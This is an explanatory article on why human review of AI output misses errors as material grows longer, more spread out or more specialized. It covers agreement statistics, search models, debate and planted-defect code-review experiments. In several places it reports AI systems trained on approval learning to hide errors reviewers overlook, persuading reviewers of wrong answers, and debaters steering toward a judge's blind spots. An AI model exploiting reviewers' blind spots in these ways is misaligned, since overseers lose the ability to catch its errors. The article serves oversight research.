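# How the reliability of human oversight falls with the length and specialization of the material

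## What reviewers do and how their reliability is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence relies largely on review, in which a person reads an AI system's output, or the record of what it did, and decides whether the work is good enough to use. The material may be program code, a legal memorandum, a research report with citations, or the log of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. People have long reviewed each other's work similarly, as referees of papers or annotators of text. A reviewer is reliable to the extent that their verdicts match the facts, and accurate verdicts are harder to reach when the material is long or specialized.

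In a typical case, a software engineer has an hour to decide whether to approve a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone must review before it is added to a project. An AI system wrote most of the request, which is two thousand lines long and changes a mail component that the engineer has used but never worked on. The engineer reads the description, tries to work out what the change is for, follows the new code into the parts of the project that depend on it, and checks whether the tests cover anything likely to break. The engineer then approves the change, rejects it or asks for revisions.

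*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from developers at a large software company. One described an AI-written fix that resolved the reported fault but would have damaged the way people view mail in nearly every case, which the team realized only after accepting the change. Another said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A third used to read less closely when the author had a good record, but that shortcut fails when nobody knows how much of the change its author has read.

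Such judgments matter for AI at several points, beginning with training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the preferred answers. These judgments vary and contain errors, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes. An answer with a mistake that raters overlook can earn the same reward as a correct one. The problem gets worse as the work gets harder. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) examines how to supply accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and check directly.

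Developers also use human verdicts as the answer key when they test a model. Errors in the key can lower the scores of correct models and raise those of plausible but wrong ones. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) argues that human labels can no longer serve as an unquestioned gold standard now that models match or exceed human raters on some kinds of judgment.

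Reviewers also serve as the last check before AI work takes effect, as the engineer does by approving it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The paper argues that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and it points to a problem specific to AI development: a flaw in research code can pass into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and removing it means retraining.

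### Length, spread, knowledge and time

When people complain that an AI output is too much to check, they may mean any of several things, and the remedies differ.

Length is the amount of material, measured in pages, lines of code, or steps in an agent's log. Long material can be easy to review. For example, a change that renames one function in three hundred files takes a while to scroll through but requires very little thought.

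Spread describes whether the evidence for a judgment lies in one place or several. A contract may give thirty days' notice on page 4 and sixty on page 71. Each clause seems fine on its own, and only a reader who has both in mind will see the fault. An error that is visible only when separate parts are compared is called a delocalized error. The other part may even lie outside the material under review. One developer who spoke to Newman and colleagues works in code repositories of 22,000 to 25,000 projects, where the AI may fail to find how an earlier project handled the same problem, and a reviewer who reads only the submitted lines cannot notice this.

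*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) draws a similar distinction for language models, separating two sources of difficulty besides length. Dispersion is how hard the needed information is to find. It rises when the information is obscure, surrounded by much irrelevant text, or given in few places. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires. *CRAwLeR* (2026) applies the distinction to legal texts full of cross-references, where no single passage is enough to answer the question. Although the scheme was written for machine tasks, it can also describe a human reviewer's task. Checking a hundred-page report has a larger scope if its conclusion rests on twenty findings than if its one false figure is stated once and can be checked on the spot.

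Specialized material requires reviewers to have knowledge that the page does not supply. Most programmers could not say whether a two-line change to an encryption routine is safe, even though it is short and all in one place.

The time allowed for a review is easy to confuse with the length of the material. A reviewer who gets one hour to read ten pages has six minutes per page, while one hour for a hundred pages leaves 36 seconds per page. If the reviewer does worse on the longer document, the cause may be its length or the shorter time per page, and this comparison can't show which. An experimenter can hold the time per page constant, but the hundred-page document then requires a ten-hour sitting, which introduces fatigue. Extra time can also partly make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, since an outsider with a free week can look things up.

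In practice, these variables tend to rise together. The pull request in the opening case is long, affects distant code, covers an unfamiliar subject and must be reviewed quickly. Finding that reviewers do badly on such changes therefore shows little about which property is responsible. The cause matters because fixing one problem can worsen another. Splitting the contract between two readers halves the length for each, but may put pages 4 and 71 with different readers, so that neither sees both.

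*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two cases in which supervision is hard to scale, when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. An early definition from 2016 focused on using limited human oversight well, while one from 2022 focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

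### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a research report makes 100 checkable claims, 10 of which are false. A reviewer marks 8 claims as false, and 6 of those 8 are false.

Recall is the share of errors that the reviewer finds, in this case 6 out of 10, or 60%. Medical studies call this sensitivity. Precision is the share of the reviewer's marks that are right, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. The other two marks are false alarms, where the reviewer mistook a correct claim for an error. The report has 90 correct claims, so the false-alarm rate is 2 in 90, or a little over 2%.

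When errors are rare, overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, mostly reflects that rarity. The reviewer got 94 of the 100 claims right, but someone who approved the whole report unread would have got 90 right, with a recall of zero. Recall also means little without precision or the false-alarm rate beside it, because a reviewer who marks every claim as wrong finds all ten errors. Whether missed errors or false alarms are worse depends on the use. A missed error in a safety check may do lasting harm, whereas a false alarm takes someone time to recheck, until there are so many that people stop checking.

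The scores also depend on what counts as finding an error. A reviewer who says "the third chapter looks off" might get credit in one study but not in another that requires localization, which means naming the exact place or step where something goes wrong. The same review would then have higher recall in the first study.

### Where the reference answer comes from

All of these measures require knowing which claims are false. Often nobody knows this for the material that most needs review, so researchers have to obtain a reference answer in one of a few imperfect ways.

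An experimenter can measure recall directly by inserting known errors into sound material and counting how many the reviewers catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI laboratories, which is to direct an AI system to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and see whether the oversight in daily use catches it. Planted errors are limited to those somebody thought of planting, and they may be cruder or more frequent than natural ones. A reviewer who suspects a test also reads more warily than usual. Measured precision suffers too, because if the experimenter missed an error in the original material, a reviewer who finds it is counted as raising a false alarm.

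A better-informed judge, someone with more expertise, more time or access to the sources, can supply the answer instead. This keeps the errors natural, but errors that the judge also misses are not counted, so the reviewer's measured recall is too high. James warns that expert groups of similar background may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. For some work, no better-informed judge exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks beyond any single expert's ability. Experts provide complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without requiring them to know the right one, and the method uses these labels to estimate how often an AI system is correct. This produces a score for the system across many questions, but does not give a reviewer the answer to a particular question.

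Finally, researchers can wait for later events to reveal errors, as when software fails, a court voids a clause, or another laboratory cannot repeat a result. The mail regression came to light this way. Bodkin and colleagues report a proposal to study such defects systematically by recording how much human and automated review each had received and how long it took to surface. Its proposers concede that these are lagging indicators. Later events also expose only the errors that cause visible trouble. Work with other errors remains recorded as correct, and researchers seldom learn whether rejected work would have been fine.

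### Agreement and kappa

Without any reference answer, researchers can still give the same items to two reviewers and count how often the verdicts coincide. That share is their agreement. Its obvious defect is that two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whether or not they read. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

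Take two reviewers who judge the same 100 claims. Each passes 90 and flags 10, and they agree on 84.

| | B passes | B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A flags** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 84%. By chance, both reviewers would pass a claim with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would flag it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The reviewers agree on two more claims than expected by chance. If each had passed 50 claims and flagged 50, with the same raw agreement, Pₑ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68.

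Statisticians call this drop in kappa a paradox, and some treat it as a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which computes chance agreement differently. For the table above, its chance term is 0.18 and AC1 is about 0.80. They cite a convention that counts values over 0.6 as high agreement and values under 0.4 as poor, so the same 100 pairs of verdicts show high agreement by AC1 and poor agreement by kappa. The results differ because chance agreement can't be observed and has to be calculated. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that this calculation depends on a model of how reviewers would allot their verdicts. Coefficients based on different models therefore measure different things.

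The lower figure is more informative for error-finding because B confirms only 2 of A's 10 flags. If the two reviewers had no flags in common, with 80 joint passes and 20 disagreements, agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would fall to about −0.11. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case, in which all the agreement is on one verdict and kappa is negative.

Correcting agreement for chance does not reveal errors that both reviewers miss. Suppose that ten of the 100 claims are false and that all ten are among the 82 that both reviewers passed. Each reviewer's recall is then zero and every flag is a false alarm, but the numbers in the table stay the same. Even reviewers with a kappa of 1 can each miss half the errors, if both flag the same five false claims and pass the other five.

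Reviewers can miss the same errors for several reasons. Two reviewers with the same training lack the same knowledge, and both can overlook a smoothly worded falsehood. Instructions that oversimplify the task will mislead them in the same direction. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and so may inflate agreement. Zec and colleagues suspected a similar problem among their evaluators, who had to sort clinical trials by design. They concluded that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the rarer designs from the common one. People who cannot see a difference tend to agree because they fall back on the usual answer.

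When a claim is either true or false and two reviewers disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. The 16 disagreements in the table therefore mean at least 16 mistakes in 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 8%. The 84 agreements don't guarantee any correct verdicts, because both reviewers may have made the same mistake. Where a text is ambiguous or the standard is a matter of taste, however, two careful reviewers may disagree without either being wrong.

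## Theory of why errors are missed

Recall and kappa measure how well reviewers do but don't explain why they miss errors. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, and a simple model can show how time, length and knowledge each limit recall, though nobody reads exactly as it assumes.

### Time, length and knowledge

Suppose a reviewer divides T minutes evenly among the n pages of a document, one of which contains an error. While reading that page, the reviewer has the same chance of noticing the error at every moment, at a rate k per minute that represents reading skill. If k is 0.5, the chance of noticing the error in the first minute is 39%. A reviewer who misses it then has a 39% chance in the next minute, and so on. The chance of still having missed the error after t minutes on the page is exp(−kt). Each page gets T/n minutes, so the chance of finding the error is 1 − exp(−kT/n).

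This holds only for errors that the reviewer knows enough to recognize. If c is the share of errors for which that is true, then

expected recall = c × (1 − exp(−kT/n))

With k = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Time | Pages | Recall if c = 1 | Recall if c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 78% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 100 | 26% | 16% |
| 5 hours | 100 | 78% | 47% |
| Unlimited | Any number | 100% | 60% |

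If review time stays fixed, making the document five times as long cuts recall from 78% to 26%. Five times as many hours restore it, because length affects recall only through the time per page. But a reviewer who can recognize only 60% of the errors will never find more than 60%. More time makes up for length but not for missing knowledge, unless the reviewer spends it learning the subject, which raises c, the share of errors they can recognize. Experimenters can therefore tell the two causes apart by allowing more time. If recall keeps climbing, length was the problem. If it levels off well short of 100%, the reviewers probably lacked knowledge.

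The formula has a precedent in military research on visual search. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) describes a 1960 experiment in which trained observers' search times for a small bright spot on a plain background followed an exponential curve. For soldiers looking for targets in real scenes, the curve needs a ceiling, because they often fail to find a target even with no time limit. People differ in both speed and ceiling. In a test with 42 observers, the highest ceiling was 76% above the average performer's on blurred images and 36% above it on sharper ones. Scanning a landscape is not much like reading a contract, so these studies support the shape of the curve but not any particular value of k or c.

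An exponential curve also implies that searchers don't remember where they have looked. *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed* (Kee, 2017) contrasts this random search with systematic search, which covers each spot once. A perfectly systematic reader who needed two minutes to find every error on a page would finish 30 pages in an hour. Recall would be 100% for the 20-page document but only 30% for the 100-page one, barely better than the 26% from random search, so searching systematically helps least when the document is far too long for the time available.

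Real reviewers work in a partly systematic order. In logs of 292 code reviews at one company, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that 37% of moves between files went to the next file in the review tool's display order (*On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*). Reviewers can also look first where they expect trouble. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer checking twelve figures from a company's accounts. Its first lookup hit the planted error 32% of the time, about twice the rate for a random choice, and nine lookups were enough to find every planted error.

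Patent offices provide some evidence about how people review under time pressure. A promotion can reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) found that after such promotions examiners search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. Promotion presumably does not reduce examiners' knowledge of their subject, so the loss of time is the likelier cause.

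### What a clean spot check is worth

A reviewer may check a few claims thoroughly instead of skimming everything. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how likely such a check is to find nothing wrong when some claims are false. If a document has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b at random without making mistakes, the chance of missing every false claim is roughly exp(−bf/n). This is the same exponential curve as before, with the number of checks in place of minutes.

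Suppose a reviewer checks five randomly chosen claims in a document that contains two false ones. The reviewer will miss both errors 22% of the time if the document has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. If half of all documents contain two errors and the rest contain none, a 10-claim document that passes this check has an 82% chance of being free of errors. An 80-claim document that passes has a 53% chance, barely above the 50% chance it had before the check. To be 80% sure that a passing document is free of errors, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

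A spot check stays informative if the number of errors grows with the length of the text. When a fifth of the claims in every unsound document are false, the chance that a passing document is sound falls only from 82% to 76% as documents get longer. Spot checks are weakest on long documents with very few errors, which good AI models tend to produce. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures in simulations with a checker that never makes mistakes, so the figures are a best case for human checkers.

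### Errors spread over several parts

The errors discussed so far are local, meaning that each sits in one place. To catch a delocalized error, such as conflicting notice periods on pages 4 and 71 of a contract, the reviewer must take in both passages and connect them. If the reviewer takes in each passage independently, with the probability the reading formula gives for a single error, the chance of taking in both is the square of that probability. In an hour-long review, this chance is 60% for the 20-page document and 7% for the 100-page one. At 100 pages, the reviewer misses two-thirds of the local errors they would have found at 20 pages, and almost nine-tenths of the delocalized ones.

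Contradictions are even harder to find if the reviewer does not know which passages might conflict. A document with n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 parts and 4,950 for 100. An hour allows 80 seconds for each of 45 comparisons, but less than one second for each of 4,950. Reviewers don't compare every pair in practice. A lawyer can search a contract for notice periods and compare those, but this method finds only the kinds of conflict that the lawyer thinks to look for.

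### How false alarms accumulate

Long material also gives reviewers more chances to object to something correct. Suppose a reviewer reads the record of an AI agent's work step by step and wrongly objects to 1% of the correct steps. If these objections are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a record of m correct steps is 1 − 0.99^m, which is 10% for 10 steps, 40% for 50 steps and 87% for 200.

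Many agents have so far stayed near the short end of this range. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

In longer records, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Take 1,000 records of 200 steps each, 100 of which contain an error. A reviewer who flags all 100 but has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step will also flag about 780 of the 900 clean records, so only about one flag in nine is right. To flag no more than 5% of the clean records, the reviewer could wrongly object to only about one correct step in 3,900. People who face this many false alarms usually start to require stronger evidence before they object, which makes them miss more real errors.

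### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Suppose two reviewers each find 76% of the errors in a document. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same error about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), and together they will find 94%.

However, some errors are harder to see than others. If the document has 100 errors, each reviewer might have a 0.9 probability of finding each of 80 easy errors and a 0.2 probability of finding each of 20 hard ones. Each reviewer still finds 76 on average, 72 easy and 4 hard. Together they find, on average, 79.2 of the easy errors but only 7.2 of the hard ones, or 86% in all. They miss 14%, more than twice the predicted share, although neither has influenced the other. In general, the share that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, so a similar second reviewer adds less when the errors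 differ more in difficulty.

A second reviewer with different strengths can add more than we would expect if the two reviewers' misses were independent. Suppose an accountant finds 90% of the financial errors in a contract and 20% of the legal ones, while a lawyer does the reverse. If half the errors are financial and half are legal, each reviewer finds 55% alone. Independence predicts that the pair would find 80%, but they would find 92%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, reached a similar conclusion about software, that the value of combining techniques depends on both how good each one is and how their successes and failures are related.

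At the other extreme, nobody in the group can detect the error. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) treats such errors as a shared blind spot, where a whole family of critics gets no signal. Ten reviewers who lack the same knowledge have the same ceiling c as one. Whether real searchers miss things independently is an open question even for simple visual targets. *What probability distribution describes search?* projects that four observers would find about 75% of targets when one finds 30%, but it also reports conflicting evidence on independence.

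### Authors who adapt to the reviewer

Learning from a reviewer's objections changes which errors an author makes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI agents that do AI safety research. Training on human approval teaches an agent to avoid the errors that people notice but not the ones they overlook, so overlooked errors make up a growing share of those that remain, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

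The earlier example document had 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones. If training removes nine-tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, 8 easy errors and 20 hard ones remain. The same reviewer, working just as well as before, now finds about 11 of the 28, so recall drops from 0.76 to 0.40.

The document has still improved, but by much less than it appears to have. About 17 errors now get past the reviewer instead of 24, a fall of only 30%, while the number found has fallen by 85%. A reviewer who found 11 errors and still assumed a recall of 76% would conclude that three or four remained. Planting errors in the old mix of types would not correct this belief, because the reviewer would still catch 76% of them.

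Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make review harder in other ways. Continued training could make errors harder to spot, so reviewers might miss more of them. Experiments have found that models trained on human approval can become better at persuading reviewers of wrong answers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being checked for hidden goals. A reviewer used to human work might not think to look at file names. Agents also produce work faster than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece, and agents with the same training are likely to repeat each other's errors.

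Human authors also write for approval, though Bowkis and colleagues think that training puts stronger pressure on AI. How strongly the argument applies depends on where the training signal comes from. If a program has to pass thorough tests, training will also remove errors that no reader would have noticed. The argument applies most strongly to what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is judging whether a body of experiments shows that an AI system is safe. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before that happens.

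### Memory and attention

The reading formula assumes that k stays constant, but people get tired. If k halved after every hour, five hours of reading the 100-page document would give a recall of 44% instead of 78%, and reading longer in the same sitting would never raise it above 45%. Resting after each hour would restore the 78%. The halving is only illustrative, but any steep decline in attention will have a similar effect.

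Psychologists also point to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at one time. A reader who reaches page 71 of the contract will notice the conflict only if they still remember page 4 or something prompts them to look back. When the material is longer or more tangled, they have more to remember between the two passages. Baum and colleagues note that a reviewer's mental load grows with the size of a code change, and the developers they consulted generally wanted related parts placed together. Researchers have also tested the role of working memory directly by planting defects in code.

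On this account, a reviewer who misses an error would recognize it if they were rested and saw both passages side by side. Better presentation and more breaks should therefore help reviewers catch many of the errors they now miss, though not those they lack the knowledge to recognize.

### When checking is easier than producing

Computer scientists have a more hopeful account, in which checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, a long logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Finding values that make the whole formula true may take an impractically long time, but anyone can check a proposed set of values by substituting them into the formula.

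An answer is easy to check only if it comes with a short proof. A list of values proves that a logical formula can be true, but no known kind of proof is as short for every formula that can't be. Review has a similar asymmetry. If someone claims that pages 4 and 71 of a contract conflict, the reviewer can confirm it with one comparison, but confirming that nothing in the contract conflicts may take thousands of comparisons. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses this asymmetry in a system that first proposes specific errors and then tests each one separately. The system found errors in published research papers that the original authors later confirmed.

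In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful prover who may be dishonest. Debate extends this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In theory, a judge limited to quick computations could then settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps only after an enormous amount of time.

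The classical theory assumes a checker who has limited computing power but carries out every step correctly. Lechner and colleagues question both assumptions. They suspect that AI's advantage over people will lie less in computation than in having learned facts that people have not, which means a low c in the reading formula. They also prove that when AI systems learn from debate, each wrong verdict by the judge can cause several extra mistakes, and arbitrarily many for some problems. In ordinary online learning, each wrong label causes roughly one.

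The kind of mistakes the judge makes also matters. If they are random, a protocol can reduce their effect by averaging the answers to many similar questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is consistently wrong about a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Even if that share is only 1% of everyday questions, the selection argument applies to questions as it does to errors, because debaters who are trained to win may learn to steer toward the ones the judge gets wrong.

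The post suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers, so that the claim wins only if its supporting argument still holds without them. One reader objected that the attacker could use every override on the few answers that a true claim depends on.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, account for human mistakes in checking. In their running example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim, and one failure ends the review. If the organizer knows in advance the limits on how often a check would let a false claim through and how often a person carries it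 out correctly, the procedure keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the AI system answers.

True claims get a weaker guarantee. The chance of accepting one is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the AI responds adequately and the human checks correctly. Each additional check is another chance for a slip to cause the rejection of a true claim, so false alarms accumulate here as well. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a 5% limit on false acceptance and a person who does 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then close to zero, since 0.9 is multiplied by itself 300 times. So many checks are needed partly because requirements are chosen at random, and the same ones come up repeatedly. Going through the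 whole list twice would take 200 checks and catch a single conflict 99% of the time, if the slips were independent.

Several small checks can be better than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large tables of numbers with the same total effort. The person can redo the whole multiplication or run five quick randomized tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. They model the chance of carrying out a check correctly as rising with effort and expertise and falling with the amount to keep in mind. Under their assumptions, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the five tests. The guarantee for correct products is slightly worse with the tests, which accept at least 91% of them, compared with 94% for the full multiplication. If the full multiplication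 imposed half the mental load they assume, it would accept at least 97% of correct products, and its limit for wrong ones would be within a fraction of a percentage point of that for the tests. They chose these loads for illustration and have not yet tested the checks on people.

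## Experiments with defects planted in code

Code suits experiments on review better than most material. A researcher can put a known fault into a working program, run it to confirm that it no longer works correctly, and count how many reviewers notice. This leaves little room to dispute that the fault is real, whereas people might disagree over whether a paragraph in a report is weak. Researchers can also put the same kind of fault into a short change and a long one, or move it from the first file to the last, and measure the effect on recall.

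### One small change and two larger ones

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had 50 people, 46 of them professional software developers, review three changes to a text editor that none of them had worked on. The changes came from the editor's real history. The two larger ones already contained three defects, and the researchers planted more to bring the total across all three changes to 22. Reviewers worked in a web page that resembled an ordinary review tool and had no time limit. They had to look only for faults that make the program behave wrongly.

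| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

To rule out the possibility that the larger changes simply contained harder defects, Baum and colleagues compared one type of mistake across changes, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. The small change contained one such swap, which 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found. Change A contained two, and between 32% and 40% of reviewers found each, depending on the swap and on whether they reviewed change A before or after change B. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A first, ten caught the swap in the small change but missed a particular one in change A, and nobody did the reverse.

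So recall fell by about half for much the same mistake, but the reviewers also spent far less time on each line. If they had read every line equally well, the reading formula from the previous section would reduce 59% recall at 16 seconds per line to about 31% at 7 seconds and 15% at 3 seconds. Change B roughly fits, at 35%. Change A does not, perhaps because much of it was code that had only been moved. Reviewers can pass over such code quickly, so line count is a poor measure of how much there is to check.

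Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the larger changes overloaded reviewers or whether reviewers chose to put in less effort. If overload were the cause, reviewers with less working memory should have had a bigger drop, but the data showed no reliable sign of that. The small change always came first, when reviewers were freshest, but tiredness probably explains little of the gap, since reviewers found the swaps in change A about as often when it came last. They did speed up from the first large review to the second, with the average time falling from 30 minutes to 21 and the average number of defects found falling from 3.7 to 3.0. That is almost a third less time and about a fifth fewer defects, as one would expect if the first minutes of a review are the most productive.

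### Delocalized defects and working memory

The swapped values are a delocalized defect, because the call looks fine until the reviewer compares it with the definition of the method it calls. Six of the 22 defects were of this sort. The averages that Baum and colleagues report allow a comparison with the other 16:

| Average share found | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
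| Delocalized defects | 76% (of 1) | 35% (of 2) | 21% (of 3) |
| Other defects | 50% (of 2) | 35% (of 7) | 41% (of 7) |

In the small change, the definition came directly before the call, and reviewers found the delocalized defect more often than the two local ones. A delocalized defect isn't necessarily hard to find when its two halves are next to each other. In the larger changes this advantage disappeared, and in change B reviewers found delocalized defects half as often as the others. The theory predicted such a pattern, because a reviewer has to notice both halves and each is easier to miss in a larger change. But six defects can't establish it, and those in change B may have been hard to find for other reasons.

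The researchers gave 45 of the reviewers a standard test of working memory, in which people memorize letters while doing sums. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, to compare the test scores with the number of defects each reviewer found. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. For delocalized defects, tau was 0.24. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 62% of pairs of reviewers, the one with the better memory score also found more of these defects, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the other defects, tau was −0.01.

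This fits the idea that people use working memory to connect distant passages but need little of it to spot a fault in one place. The relationship is modest, though. Almost everyone who found many delocalized defects had a high score, but many people with high scores found few. Finding these defects was more strongly related to review time (tau = 0.44). Across all defects, reviewers found about one more for every extra 15 minutes they spent. These results give little reason to think that good reviewers are simply born with good memories, but they are correlations, and a conscientious person may both take longer and read better.

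### Changing the order of the code

If distance makes defects harder to see, putting related code together should help. Baum and colleagues had earlier proposed ordering code this way, and they tested the idea on the two large changes. Each reviewer saw one change in one order and the other in a different order. Some orders kept related parts together, such as a method and the code that calls it, while others scattered them.

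Eighteen reviewers compared a recommended order with a scattered one in which each file stayed whole. They found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the recommended order and 5.5 with the scattered one, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. For another 18, whose orders could split files up, the median was higher with the recommended order but the mean was higher with the scattered one. The remaining 14 compared two scattered orders and did about equally well with both. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants and had only 50, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Twenty-six reviewers called the scattered version more complicated and 13 said the opposite, which shows that they noticed the order but not that it affected what they found.

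The order in which files appear may matter too. Popular review tools show files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one review comment from a person. Files near the top received more comments than files near the bottom. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether a file contained tests, since test files get fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet.

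The correlation was weak, about −0.2 on a scale where −1 would mean that later files always got fewer comments. A comment also doesn't always mean that a reviewer found a defect, and files at the bottom might have had fewer problems. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) instead examines bugs that reviewers missed in working projects.

### Moving a defect from the first file to the last

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether a file's position affects recall by giving 106 people a code change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the participants. No participant knew beforehand that defects had been planted. Swapping the files is a cleaner test than comparing a small change with a large one, because the defect, its file and the total amount of code stay the same.

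One defect was a corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends each option in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for Britain and then continued to the next option, which doubled the cost.

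| Participants who found the defect | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. With the file first, 34 people found the defect and 22 missed it, so the odds were 34/22, or 1.55. With the file last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, so the odds were 18/32, or 0.56. The share of people who found it fell less steeply, from 61% to 36%.

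If position had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 90 experiments. For the missing break, the gap is in the same direction but smaller, and chance would produce one at least as large about a third of the time. Position may still have affected this defect, since the 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts is consistent with coming first multiplying the odds by anything from 0.7 to 3.1. The estimate for the corner case, 2.75, is well inside that range, so the experiment does not establish that position affected the two defects differently.

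Fregnan and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the corner case takes more mental effort to find, so its detection falls more when reviewers' attention declines. To find it, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice the mismatch. An experienced programmer can recognize a missing break without understanding the rest of the program, because it is a familiar pattern. One participant who found the missing break had got used to checking for break statements after forgetting them in the past. Another, who missed the corner case, admitted to not reading the documentation carefully enough. Overall, the two defects were about equally hard to find, with 52 people finding the corner case and 50 finding the missing break.

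Time may also be part of the explanation. The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. If that were the only difference, and everyone could recognize both defects, the reading formula would predict a fall from 61% to 48% for the corner case and from 52% to 41% for the missing break. The actual figure for the missing break was 43%, close to the prediction. The figure for the corner case was 36%, lower than predicted, which could reflect fading attention, although with 50 people in the group it could also be chance.

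After the researchers revealed the defects, 73% of participants said the file's position had made no difference to whether they found the corner case. Reviewers who don't notice the effect are unlikely to correct for it by starting at a different file.

### Reviewing AI-written code

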